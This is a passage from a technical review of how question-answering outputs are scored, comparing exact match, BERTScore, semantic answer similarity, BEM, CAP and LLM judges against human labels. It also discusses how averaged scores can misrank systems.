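If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best rule is to accept an answer whenever it is more likely to be correct than wrong. That depends on its BERTScore and on how common correct answers are. Among the GPT-3.5 answers that containment match rejected, 57 were correct and 20 wrong on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, 61 were correct and 138 wrong, so wrong answers were about 2.3 times as common. A HotpotQA answer should pass only if its score is at least 2.3 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, while a TriviaQA answer can pass even if its score is somewhat more common among wrong answers. The best threshold is therefore probably higher on HotpotQA, even with the same encoder.

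Someone has to label a sample of answers from the same dataset and system, choose the BERTScore threshold on part of the sample, and check it on the rest. The most useful answers to label are those that exact match rejects, because the answers it accepts are almost always right. If a false positive is worse than a false negative, as it might be for medical advice, the threshold should be higher.

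### Whether the two scores bracket true accuracy

Exact match is strict and BERTScore is lenient, but the data of Badshah and Sajjad support using only the exact match average as a bound on true accuracy, in this case a floor. Containment match accepted fewer answers than people did for all 25 combinations of model and dataset. The data don't support using the BERTScore average as a ceiling.

The lower bound was often far below the accuracy people judged, though. The smallest gap was 16.3 points, for Mistral on HotpotQA. The largest was 67.4 points, for Mixtral on FreshQA, where containment match accepted 18.6% of the answers and people accepted 86.0%, so the bound was not much use. Strict exact match would usually give an even lower bound. Accuracy could also fall below the bound if a dataset had many wrong references or a system often mentioned the reference while denying it, but neither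 happened often enough here to matter.

BERTScore accepted fewer answers than people did in 6 of the 25 combinations, three of which involved Llama, so its score is not an upper bound on accuracy. On AmbigQA, BERTScore put Llama's accuracy at 63.0% and people put it at 67.0%. The kappa of 0.283 implies that BERTScore was wrong about 98 of the 300 answers, rejecting 55 correct ones and accepting 43 wrong ones. The two accuracies differ by only four points because most of these errors cancelled out.

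Older data from Wang and colleagues show the same pattern. They compared five systems on two datasets, and their paper reports two slightly different sets of human accuracy figures. The string-matching score never exceeds the human figure in either set. BERTScore is below the human figure in eight of the ten comparisons under one set and in five of the ten under the other.

A researcher could make BERTScore an upper bound on accuracy by lowering the threshold far enough, since the lowest threshold accepts every answer. But knowing how low is enough requires human labels, which the researcher could use to estimate accuracy directly.

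Acceptance by exact match is strong evidence that an answer is correct, so accepted answers need little further checking. On HotpotQA, this covers 101 of GPT-3.5's 300 answers. Rejection by both metrics is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Of the 60 HotpotQA answers that both rejected, at most 11 were correct, but on TriviaQA up to half of the answers that both rejected may have been correct. For answers that exact match rejects, BERTScore is useful mainly for deciding which to check first.

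### Checking the answer separately

Researchers can sometimes avoid having to resolve the disagreement by extracting the part of an answer that matters and checking that. *RAMoEA-QA* (Bertolino, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions about recordings of coughs and breathing. It reports exact match and BERTScore for the whole reply, and separately checks whether the reply contains the right diagnosis.

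For questions about a diagnosis or its severity, a program cleans up the reply and looks for one of the dataset's labels, such as "COPD" (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). For yes/no questions, it looks for "yes" or "no". It then compares the label it finds with the correct one and ignores the rest of the sentence. On these questions, exact match averaged 0.58, BERTScore averaged 0.89, and the share of correct labels was 0.72.

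The gap between 0.58 and 0.72 came entirely from one of the five datasets, Respiratory@TR, which asks how severe a patient's COPD is. On the other four, exact match and label accuracy were identical. Three groups of questions show how differently the scores can behave:

| Questions | Correct label | Exact match | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAUH, yes/no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KAUH, open-ended diagnosis | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
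| Respiratory@TR, open-ended severity | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

On the open-ended KAUH questions, every answer that failed exact match had the wrong diagnosis. On the open-ended Respiratory@TR questions, 80% of the answers failed exact match, and all of those had the right severity. The average BERTScores differ by only 0.08. The groups are small (the two datasets have 45 and 70 test questions across all formats), but they show that answers that fail exact match can be all correct or all wrong while BERTScore hardly changes.

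BERTScore also overrated LTU, a general audio model that Bertolino and colleagues tested for comparison. LTU had an average BERTScore of 0.90, the same as their own system, but gave the correct label only 18% of the time, against 72% for their system. It often declined to answer, even though they had instructed it always to give an answer. When the reference was "The diagnosis for the patient is a lower respiratory tract infection", LTU replied that the diagnosis "cannot be determined". Such a reply repeats much of the reference's wording but contains no diagnosis.

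Numerical answers need a different check. Bertolino and colleagues extract the first number in the reply and measure how far it is from the correct one. For a patient breathing 11.4 times a minute, their system answered 11.33 and another general audio model answered 24. Exact match gives both answers 0, but the errors are 0.07 and 12.6. A reply without a number has no error to measure, so a model could lower its average error by declining hard questions. Bertolino and colleagues therefore also report how often they could extract a number.

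Extraction can also go wrong, because the first number in a reply may not be the answer, and a reply can mention a diagnosis in order to rule it out. It works only for questions whose answers are numbers or come from a short list of labels. For the question about the surgeon's school, a program would need a list of every medical school and every name people use for it.

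## Settling disputed answers with models that read the question

Acceptance by exact match usually settles the matter, but BERTScore does little to sort the answers that exact match rejects. A researcher can therefore score answers in three steps:

1. Accept every answer that matches a reference.
2. Give the rest to a stronger check, usually a model that reads the question as well as the two answers.
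3. Have people label a sample, to measure how often the check is wrong.

The candidates for step 2 take different inputs and return different outputs:

| Check | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic answer similarity | Answer and reference | Similarity from 0 to 1 |
| Answer-equivalence classifier | Question, answer and reference | Probability that the answer is equivalent |
| CAP | Question, answer and reference, rewritten as two statements | Score from 0 to 1 |
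| LLM judge | Question, answer, reference and written instructions | Verdict or grade |

### Semantic answer similarity

BERTScore encodes the answer and the reference separately. Risch and colleagues instead used a cross-encoder, which takes both texts as one input with a separator between them, so it can compare words across the two as it processes them. Their cross-encoder is a large RoBERTa model trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and they named its output semantic answer similarity (SAS). For a SQuAD-style question about how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the answer "tens of thousands" gets a SAS of 0.55 against the reference "40,000", close to the human rating of 0.50.

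Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, repeated the tests after removing duplicates and vague questions and correcting some labels. Their figures are also easier to interpret, because the correlations that Risch and colleagues call Spearman's rho appear to be Pearson correlations. For German answers that share no words with the reference, Risch and colleagues report 0.49 for SAS, while Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found a Pearson correlation of 0.49 and a rho of 0.43. The table gives the rho values from the repeated tests, measured against human labels.

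| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-Open, no shared words | NQ-Open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, general encoder | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore, encoder trained on sentence similarity | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| The same encoder, trained further on names | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| SAS | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Training an encoder on sentence similarity improved BERTScore in every column. SAS was better still when the texts shared some words, as "Harvard Law School" and "Harvard Medical School" do. It had no advantage when they shared none, which was the case for 3,030 of the 3,559 NQ-Open pairs.

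Names caused the most errors among the NQ-Open answers that people accepted but SAS scored near 0. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus therefore built a training set of 39,593 name pairs from a list of American public figures. In 14,131 pairs, both names belonged to the same person. The remaining pairs were random, and SAS supplied their labels. Training on these pairs raised BERTScore's rho on NQ-Open answers with no shared words only from 0.23 to 0.26.

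SAS also handles numbers poorly. The pair "11" and "eleven" scores 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in the reverse order, although the order of two equivalent answers should make no difference. Like BERTScore, SAS doesn't take the question as input.

### A classifier trained on answer equivalence

Bulian and colleagues trained a model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. To get realistic mistakes, they divided the SQuAD training questions into five parts and trained five question answering models, each on four of the parts. Each model then answered the questions in the part it had not seen. Three other systems answered the development questions.

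Raters saw the passage, the question, the reference and one system's answer, and answered up to four yes/no questions. They first said whether the answer was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they said whether it met the two conditions for answer equivalence, and an answer that met both counted as equivalent. If it did not, they also said whether it removed important information and whether it added something unhelpful. The raters gave 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, and two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time.

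The classifier BERT matching (BEM) is a basic BERT model that reads the answer, the reference and the question as one text and returns the probability that the answer is equivalent to the reference. On one system's answers, it agreed with the raters 89.3% of the time without the question as input and 90.7% with it. Adding the passage lowered agreement to 89.5%, perhaps because the passage is long and seldom matters.

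On the test set, BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of pairs, compared with 82.9% for token F1 and 70.9% for BERTScore with a tuned threshold. Agreement was 84.6% for a version of BEM that did not distinguish the reference from the candidate, which supports the view that equivalence depends on which answer is the reference. BEM also needed fewer references. With one reference per question, it estimated the accuracy of Luke, the strongest system, at 93.0%, which closes more than half of the gap between token F1 and the human labels.

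However, every answer in BEM's training data was a span copied from a passage. Bulian and colleagues warned that the classifier generally accepts a more specific answer, even though a generative model may have invented the extra detail. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) later scored answers that Wang and colleagues had collected from five systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat. BEM gave wrong answers an average score of 0.40, while containment match accepted only 6% of them. BEM is therefore a poor second step for chat answers, despite its good results on SQuAD.

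### CAP and its eight classes of answer

Chat models often add to a correct answer or leave part of it out, so judging their answers only as equivalent or not is coarse. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) divides answers into eight classes and tests whether a metric's scores follow the classes' order of quality. It also proposes a metric, Context-Aware Precision (CAP). The table lists the classes with CAP's average score for each on the human-labelled part of the data.

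| Class | Meaning | Average CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 0.87 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | 0.32 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | 0.50 |
| Partial | Only part of what the question asks for | 0.78 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | 0.38 |
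| Invalid | Wrong | 0.15 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 0.04 |

The first three classes rank equally at the top, and the others follow in the order shown. "Name three cities in Europe" has many alternative-correct answers, and an answer that names only two cities is partial. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is a choice, and that partial answers might rank above wordy ones in some applications.

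Their benchmark has 8,827 examples based on three multiple-choice datasets, with questions from primary school to university level. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one fit a given class. Two people relabelled 1,638 examples, one person per example, and their labels agreed with the intended classes at a kappa of 0.78. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes.

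CAP first uses a small language model to combine the question with the reference into one statement, and the question with the answer into another. For the running example, the statements are "The surgeon graduated from Harvard Medical School" and "The surgeon graduated from the School of Medicine at Harvard". A DeBERTa model trained on natural language inference then reads the two statements in both orders. Each time, it returns the probabilities that the first statement entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The score for one direction is

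D(a → b) = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

and the two directions combine into

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → answer) + 0.15 × D(answer → reference)

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for entailment and 0.04 for neutral in both directions, for a score of 0.96. If "Harvard Law School" gets 0.02 and 0.10, its score is 0.05. So if the model distinguishes between the two schools, CAP ranks the correct answer higher, which neither token F1 nor BERTScore did.

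Yotkova and colleagues measured pairwise ranking accuracy on the 7,827 test examples. This is the share of answer pairs from different classes in which the better answer scores higher. Guessing gets 50%. BERTScore got 56.2%, and CAP got 77.7%. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, got 61.1%. The two answers in a pair can belong to different questions, so the test resembles applying one threshold to a whole dataset. The next table shows the accuracy on four difficult comparisons, in per cent.

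| Better answer against worse answer | BERTScore | COMET | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent against partial | 51.9 | 47.4 | 59.7 |
| Correct with true additions against partial | 32.0 | 26.9 | 16.3 |
| Correct with true additions against correct with false ones | 30.9 | 41.6 | 69.5 |
| Alternative-correct against invalid | 57.2 | 61.0 | 73.2 |

CAP usually scores a partial answer above a correct answer with true additions because it gives D(reference → answer) a weight of 0.85 and the other direction only 0.15. The reference entails the partial answer "Harvard", so in the ideal case D(reference → answer) is 1. The other direction is neutral and scores 0.30, so CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. For a correct answer that adds the year of graduation, the two scores swap, and CAP is 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. With equal weights, both answers would get 0.65. On the validation data,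 equal weights lowered pairwise accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%, so a researcher who scores wordy chat answers loses little accuracy by using them.

Alternative-correct answers cause a different problem, because if the reference is Jupiter and Mars is also a right answer, neither statement entails the other. Such answers were common when Yotkova and colleagues asked three language models 1,000 of the questions and had people classify the answers. They made up nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's answers, though questions that began as multiple choice probably have more alternative answers than most. GPT-4o's alternative-correct answers had an average CAP of 0.32, compared with 0.26 for its invalid answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the invalid answers scored higher, averaging 0.39 compared with 0.27 for the alternative-correct ones.

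Mistakes in rewriting can also affect the score. People checked a sample of the statements written to train the rewriting model and found that 90% were correct overall, but about 43% of the statements for questions with a long introduction were wrong or had changed the meaning. Yotkova and colleagues showed that CAP improves on similarity metrics, but they did not compare it with BEM or an LLM judge, so their results do not show that it is the best available check.

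### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge as a tie-breaker. Under its prompt, the judge should give a 1 if the answer expresses, implies or contains the reference, and a 0 if the answer is wrong or irrelevant, or if reaching the reference from it would take strong inference. When a reply states a final answer, the judge should consider only that. Agreement with manual labels varied widely by model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for Qwen3 235B, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.74 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

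Judges can do well on structured answers too. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asks for lists of three to ten facts, such as the awards a film won. A program pairs each item in a system's list with the most similar reference item, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B judges each pair. On 3,313 items, the judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. A simple cut-off on word overlap did only slightly worse, at 89.3% and 0.74, because most items are names, dates or titles.

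When judges are wrong, they more often reject a correct answer than accept a wrong one. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports 93.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.86 on 200 responses in several languages, and most of the judge's errors were again rejections of correct answers.

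Small local judges performed much worse in Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people rated 300 responses from 0 to 100, and their ratings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters. The Pearson correlation with the average human rating was 0.28 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both judges scored responses too high on average, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 10.

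These correlations are weak evidence of how well models check short answers against a reference. Tiwari's judges had no reference, most of the questions were not factual, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. On the factual questions, the correlations rose to 0.59 and 0.68. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters ranked the responses of one model almost exactly as GPT-OSS-120B did, with rho above 0.96. This comparison did not include human ratings, but it suggests that a small model can judge answers adequately when it has a reference and only short items to compare.

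The wording of the prompt also matters, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) finds that its effect varies between judge models, so a prompt tuned on one model may not suit its replacement. The paper also cites an earlier test of five judges in 25 languages, in which the average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was only about 0.3. Agreement was lower in languages with little training text. *JudgeSense* (2026) provides a benchmark for testing whether a judge's verdict changes when someone rewords the same request.

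### When the judge and the reference conflict

A judge has two sources for the right answer, the reference and what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. They replaced the references for questions from four datasets with wrong ones, such as Jens Lehmann in place of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. For each question, they wrote one full-sentence answer to fit the original reference and another to fit the wrong one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the answer that fits the reference it receives and reject the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

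The table shows accuracy on science questions, in per cent. The random replacements came from other questions with the same type of answer, and the plausible ones from GPT-5.

| Judge | Random: original reference | Random: replaced reference | Plausible: original reference | Plausible: replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
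| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

In most errors, the judges rejected answers that matched the replaced reference. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the new reference, which shows that the judges could follow the instructions and that the conflict caused the errors. More detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Larger models weren't consistently better, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 were much more reliable.

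Science questions are the hardest case, because their answers are well known and do not change. The more practical danger is a reference newer than the judge's training data, such as the name of an office's current holder. A judge can also ignore a reference that is merely unexpected. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", for which the reference concerned the cast of the 2003 film. A system replied that the two characters in the book have no names. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted this answer although it did not match the reference, and it is hard to call that verdict unreasonable.

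Judges also make the opposite mistake and reject true answers because the reference list is incomplete. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that annotators judged factually correct. LLM judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Their own grader, FactForm, combines the two sources in a fixed order. A language model writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone, so the answer cannot influence the evidence, and summarises the results in a short note. A judge then fills in a form. If the answer matches a reference, it gets full credit without the note. Otherwise the judge relies on the note, and uses its own knowledge only when the note is inconclusive. A program turns the form into a score and lowers it sharply if the answer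 contains a false statement about what the question asked.

Feng and colleagues finalized the method before scoring 998 new answers. Annotators then labeled 400 of those answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. In the table, the error on wrong answers is their average score, and the error on correct answers is 1 minus their average score.

| Grader | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Average of the two |
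|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Containment match | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| LLM judge with references, yes/no verdict | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm accepted more wrong answers than the yes/no judge but rejected far fewer correct ones. The test favours a grader with access to facts, because human labellers judged whether each answer was true. They labelled as true about 30% of the answers that the original dataset marked incorrect. FactForm is thus a good second step for measuring how often a system is right, but not for checking whether its answers agree with a particular document.

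### Cost and repeatability

Word-overlap metrics took about 10 seconds to score the NQ-Open pairs on an ordinary four-core computer, BERTScore about 3 minutes and SAS about 10 minutes, according to Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus. A graphics card would make BERTScore and SAS considerably faster. BEM needs one pass through a small model. CAP first runs a model that writes the statements, then needs two passes through a larger model than BEM's.

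LLM judges need much more computation, but they are now cheap to run on short answers. If a prompt with the question, reference and answer takes 300 tokens, judging 10,000 answers takes 3 million input tokens. At the $0.17 per million that *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* lists for its best judge, that input costs about 50 cents. Output costs extra, especially if the judge reasons before it answers, and a method like FactForm adds the cost of searching and writing a note for each question.

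A greater drawback of language-model judges is that their scores are harder to repeat. BERTScore, SAS, BEM and CAP are nearly as repeatable as exact match if the model files and software stay the same. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran scored the same responses five times with GPT-OSS-120B, at a setting that lets the output vary. Only 86% to 90% of the responses got the same score every time, but a model's average score moved by at most 0.0017. They chose a judge with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the evaluation, whereas a company can change or withdraw a judge that it hosts.

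A judge may also decline to give a verdict. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that graders marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out would make a system look less accurate. Consistent scores are also not evidence that a judge is accurate. Tiwari's LLaMA judge gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses, compared with 92% for the Qwen judge, but it agreed less with people.

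### Which answers people should check

Judges mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so people reviewing their decisions should spend most of their time on the rejections. In *Beyond Case Law*, 28% of the answers that the judge rejected were correct, while only 1.4% of those it accepted were wrong. Disagreement between two checks also helps identify answers to review. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three LLM judges, and a random 233 of the remaining 831. They weighted the random answers more heavily, so each stood for about 3.6 answers on average. Without the weights, the difficult cases would have made every grader look worse than it was.

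The sample must be large enough to reveal a weak judge. The check in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* found one error in 30 verdicts, or 97% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 99%. The 200 responses in *On the Tip of the Tongue* gave a narrower interval, 88.6% to 95.8%, around 93.0%.

The HotpotQA answers from GPT-3.5 show what the three steps could achieve together. Containment match left 61 correct and 138 wrong answers for the second step. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 85% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones, as the judge in *Beyond Case Law* did with legal answers. It would accept about 52 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, and reject 9 correct ones. That makes 13 mistakes, compared with 61 for containment match alone and 100 for BERTScore. The judge would probably make more mistakes than this, because the answers that remain after string matching are harder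 to judge than a full set. If people then labelled 50 of the 143 answers that the judge had rejected, they should find about three correct ones, and the researcher could estimate from that rate that nine of the 143 were correct.

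## What goes wrong when either score is averaged over a dataset

Papers that compare question answering systems usually report one average per system. False positives and false negatives offset each other in an average, but exact match produces almost only false negatives. If exact match rejects one system's correct answers more often than another's, the better system can get the lower average.

### The averaging equation

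Let a be a system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that people label correct. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of its correct answers that a metric accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of its wrong answers that the metric accepts. Correct answers make up a fraction a of the total and contribute TPR × a to the average. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). For any metric that returns 1 or 0,

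average = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

On HotpotQA, for example, people accepted 162 of GPT-3.5's 300 answers, so a is 0.54. BERTScore accepted 151 of the 162 correct answers (0.932) and 89 of the 138 wrong ones (0.645). The equation gives 0.932 × 0.54 + 0.645 × 0.46 = 0.80, the study's reported average. Containment match accepted 101 of the correct answers (0.623) and none of the wrong ones, which gives 0.623 × 0.54 = 0.337.

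Rearranging the equation shows how the average responds to accuracy:

average = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

If the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) stay fixed, the average score rises linearly with accuracy, with slope TPR − FPR. The slope here is 0.62 for containment match and 0.29 for BERTScore, so a ten-point gain in accuracy would raise the averages by 6.2 and 2.9 points.

Two systems with the same TPR and FPR therefore keep their true order, though the gap between them shrinks. Systems with different rates may be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose exact match accepts no wrong answers. System A is 60% accurate, and exact match accepts half of its correct answers. System B is 55% accurate, and exact match accepts 70% of its correct answers. A scores 30.0% and B scores 38.5%. B would still score higher if exact match accepted only 55% of its correct answers, so a small difference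 in how two systems word their answers can cancel a five-point lead.

Researchers often average raw BERTScores without a threshold. The average is then

average = a × (mean score of correct answers) + (1 − a) × (mean score of wrong answers)

If correct answers have a mean BERTScore of 0.92 and wrong ones 0.86, the dataset average is 0.86 + 0.06a, where a is accuracy, so a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the average by 0.006. A change in wording can easily have the same effect, since a system with 60% accuracy also gains 0.006 if the mean score of its correct answers rises from 0.92 to 0.93. Rescaling doesn't help, because it enlarges both changes by the same factor.

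### Rankings that flip

Badshah and Sajjad compared both metrics with human labels, and their results include real examples of these flips. The table shows the percentage of FreshQA answers accepted, with each system's rank in brackets.

| System | People | Containment match | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.0 (1) | 18.6 (4) | 89.7 (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.3 (2) | 31.3 (1) | 88.0 (3) |
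| Mistral 7B | 81.7 (3) | 15.6 (5) | 80.0 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.7 (4) | 25.6 (2) | 81.3 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.7 (5) | 24.6 (3) | 89.3 (2) |

The five systems form ten pairs. Containment match ordered five of those pairs the same way people did, which is no better than chance, and BERTScore ordered six that way.

Containment match ranked Mixtral fourth because it accepted only about 22% of Mixtral's correct answers, compared with about 35% of GPT-3.5's. These shares assume that every answer it accepted was correct, as nearly all were. Both shares are low, perhaps because some FreshQA questions have a false premise. A correct reply to such a question has to explain the mistake, which it can do in many ways without repeating the reference.

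BERTScore ranked GPT-3.5 second because it accepted so many of the model's wrong answers. People judged 29.3% of GPT-3.5's answers wrong, but BERTScore rejected only 10.7%, so it must have accepted at least 63% of the wrong ones.

TriviaQA gives a cleaner example, because the published kappas make it possible to work out both rates:

| System | True accuracy | TPR of BERTScore | FPR of BERTScore | Average by BERTScore |
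|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.7% | 0.97 (276 of 284) | 0.38 (6 of 16) | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 0.97 (244 of 251) | 0.80 (39 of 49) | 94.3% |

BERTScore accepted the same share of correct answers from both systems, but it accepted twice the share of wrong answers from Mistral as from the other, which erased an eleven-point difference in accuracy. Mistral had the lowest accuracy of the five systems on TriviaQA but the second-highest average BERTScore.

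### The answering prompt

A system's average score can change when only the answering prompt changes. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same questions about long personal conversations under three answering prompts. The average token F1 was 18.7% and 36.1% with two prompts from earlier papers, and 52.9% with a third that asked for terse answers.

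They explain the effect with a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" has a token F1 of 1, and "The country is Sweden" has 0.40 (or 0.50 with the SQuAD script, which deletes "The"). Exact match would be 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, and BERTScore would also be lower for the second.

Chen, Gu and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point swing to wordiness. Some of it could be a real change in accuracy, since a prompt can also affect how often a model is right, but probably not much. When Kamalloo and colleagues added examples to InstructGPT's prompt, exact match rose far more than accuracy by human labels. The swing is also large compared with the differences such studies try to measure. When Chen, Gu and colleagues compared ten memory methods on the same kind of questions, using an LLM judge, the methods were at most 21.5 points apart.

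Two papers that test one model with different prompts can therefore report very different scores for it. Giving every system the same prompt removes this problem, but the systems may still word their answers differently. Badshah and Sajjad used the same prompt for all five models, and containment match still accepted different shares of the models' correct answers. Reporting the average length of each system's answers next to its score helps, because a large difference in length suggests that the metric treats the systems differently.

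Replacing the metric with an LLM judge reduces the effect of wordiness, but the scores then depend on the judge's prompt. Chen, Gu and colleagues warn that a lenient prompt can reverse the ranking of methods on conversational questions, and they used a strict one throughout.

### Mixing kinds of question

Rankings can flip even when a metric treats every system the same way. Suppose half of a dataset's questions ask for names and half for explanations. For every system, exact match accepts 80% of correct names, 20% of correct explanations and no wrong answers.

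| | Names correct | Explanations correct | True accuracy | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| System B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 33% |

System B is 15 points more accurate, but its average score is 3 points lower. Each correct name adds four times as much to the average as each correct explanation, so the average mostly measures how well a system answers questions about names.

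Averages over several datasets have the same weakness. Containment match accepted about 80% of GPT-3.5's correct answers on TriviaQA, which lists many references per question, but 62% on HotpotQA and 35% on FreshQA. An increase in the share of correct answers on TriviaQA will therefore raise the average score more than the same increase on FreshQA.

A stranger reversal can happen when systems answer different questions, for example because each may decline some and the researcher averages over the questions it attempted:

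| | Names matched | Explanations matched | All matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 63 of 90 (70%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| System D | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

System D scores higher on both names and explanations, but its overall average is 14 points lower because it attempted more explanations. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It cannot occur when both systems answer the same questions and every question counts equally.

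Length and type also affect BERTScore. In *CRISS*, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot for cancer registrars, who turn medical records into standard codes for public health statistics. They ran 22 model configurations on 208 questions that experts had sorted by difficulty. Two LLM judges also rated every response from 1 to 5.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean BERTScore, all configurations | 0.507 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
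| Judges' rating of the best configuration | 4.39 | 4.25 | 2.94 |

BERTScore rose as the questions got harder, while the judges' ratings fell. Seth and colleagues suggest that responses to hard questions shared more terminology with the references. Reference length probably contributed too. An easy question asks for a code, such as C67.9 for the bladder, and a chatbot that answers with a paragraph of explanation gets low precision because the reference is so short.

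The judges' ratings are not human labels, and the prompt stated how difficult each question was, which may have influenced the ratings. But the BERTScores imply that the systems answered the ambiguous real cases in the hard group better than the simple code lookups in the easy group, which would be surprising.

The same study shows that an average BERTScore can penalise caution. Proprietary models hedged, asked for more information or declined to answer in 23.1% of responses, compared with 15.3% for models that ran locally. The local models had the higher mean BERTScore, 0.580 against 0.540. Replying that the record lacks a necessary detail may be the best response, but such a reply shares little with a reference that gives a code. Seth and colleagues warn that the local models may have scored well partly because they gave a definite answer more often.

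Reporting a separate average for each type of answer makes these problems visible. In the invented example, it would show that system B is far better at explanations. But each group contains fewer questions, so its average is less precise.

### Long answers scored all or nothing

Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so it becomes harsher as answers get longer. If a system gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

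p × p × … × p = p^L

The next table compares this with the average BERTScore the same answers would get if every right token had a similarity of 1 and every wrong token had a similarity of 0.7.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 3 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.970 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.985 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.997 |

From the top row to the bottom row, exact match on ten-token answers rises by 55 points and BERTScore rises by 0.027. The error rate per token falls from 10% to 1%, but a reader can't tell that from either average.

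Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to explain reports that some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. They argued that accuracy per token improves smoothly and that all-or-nothing metrics make this improvement look sudden. More than 92% of the sudden jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved exact match or a similar all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

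They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the correct result got longer, as the formula predicts. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to reach the correct result, gave a smooth curve.

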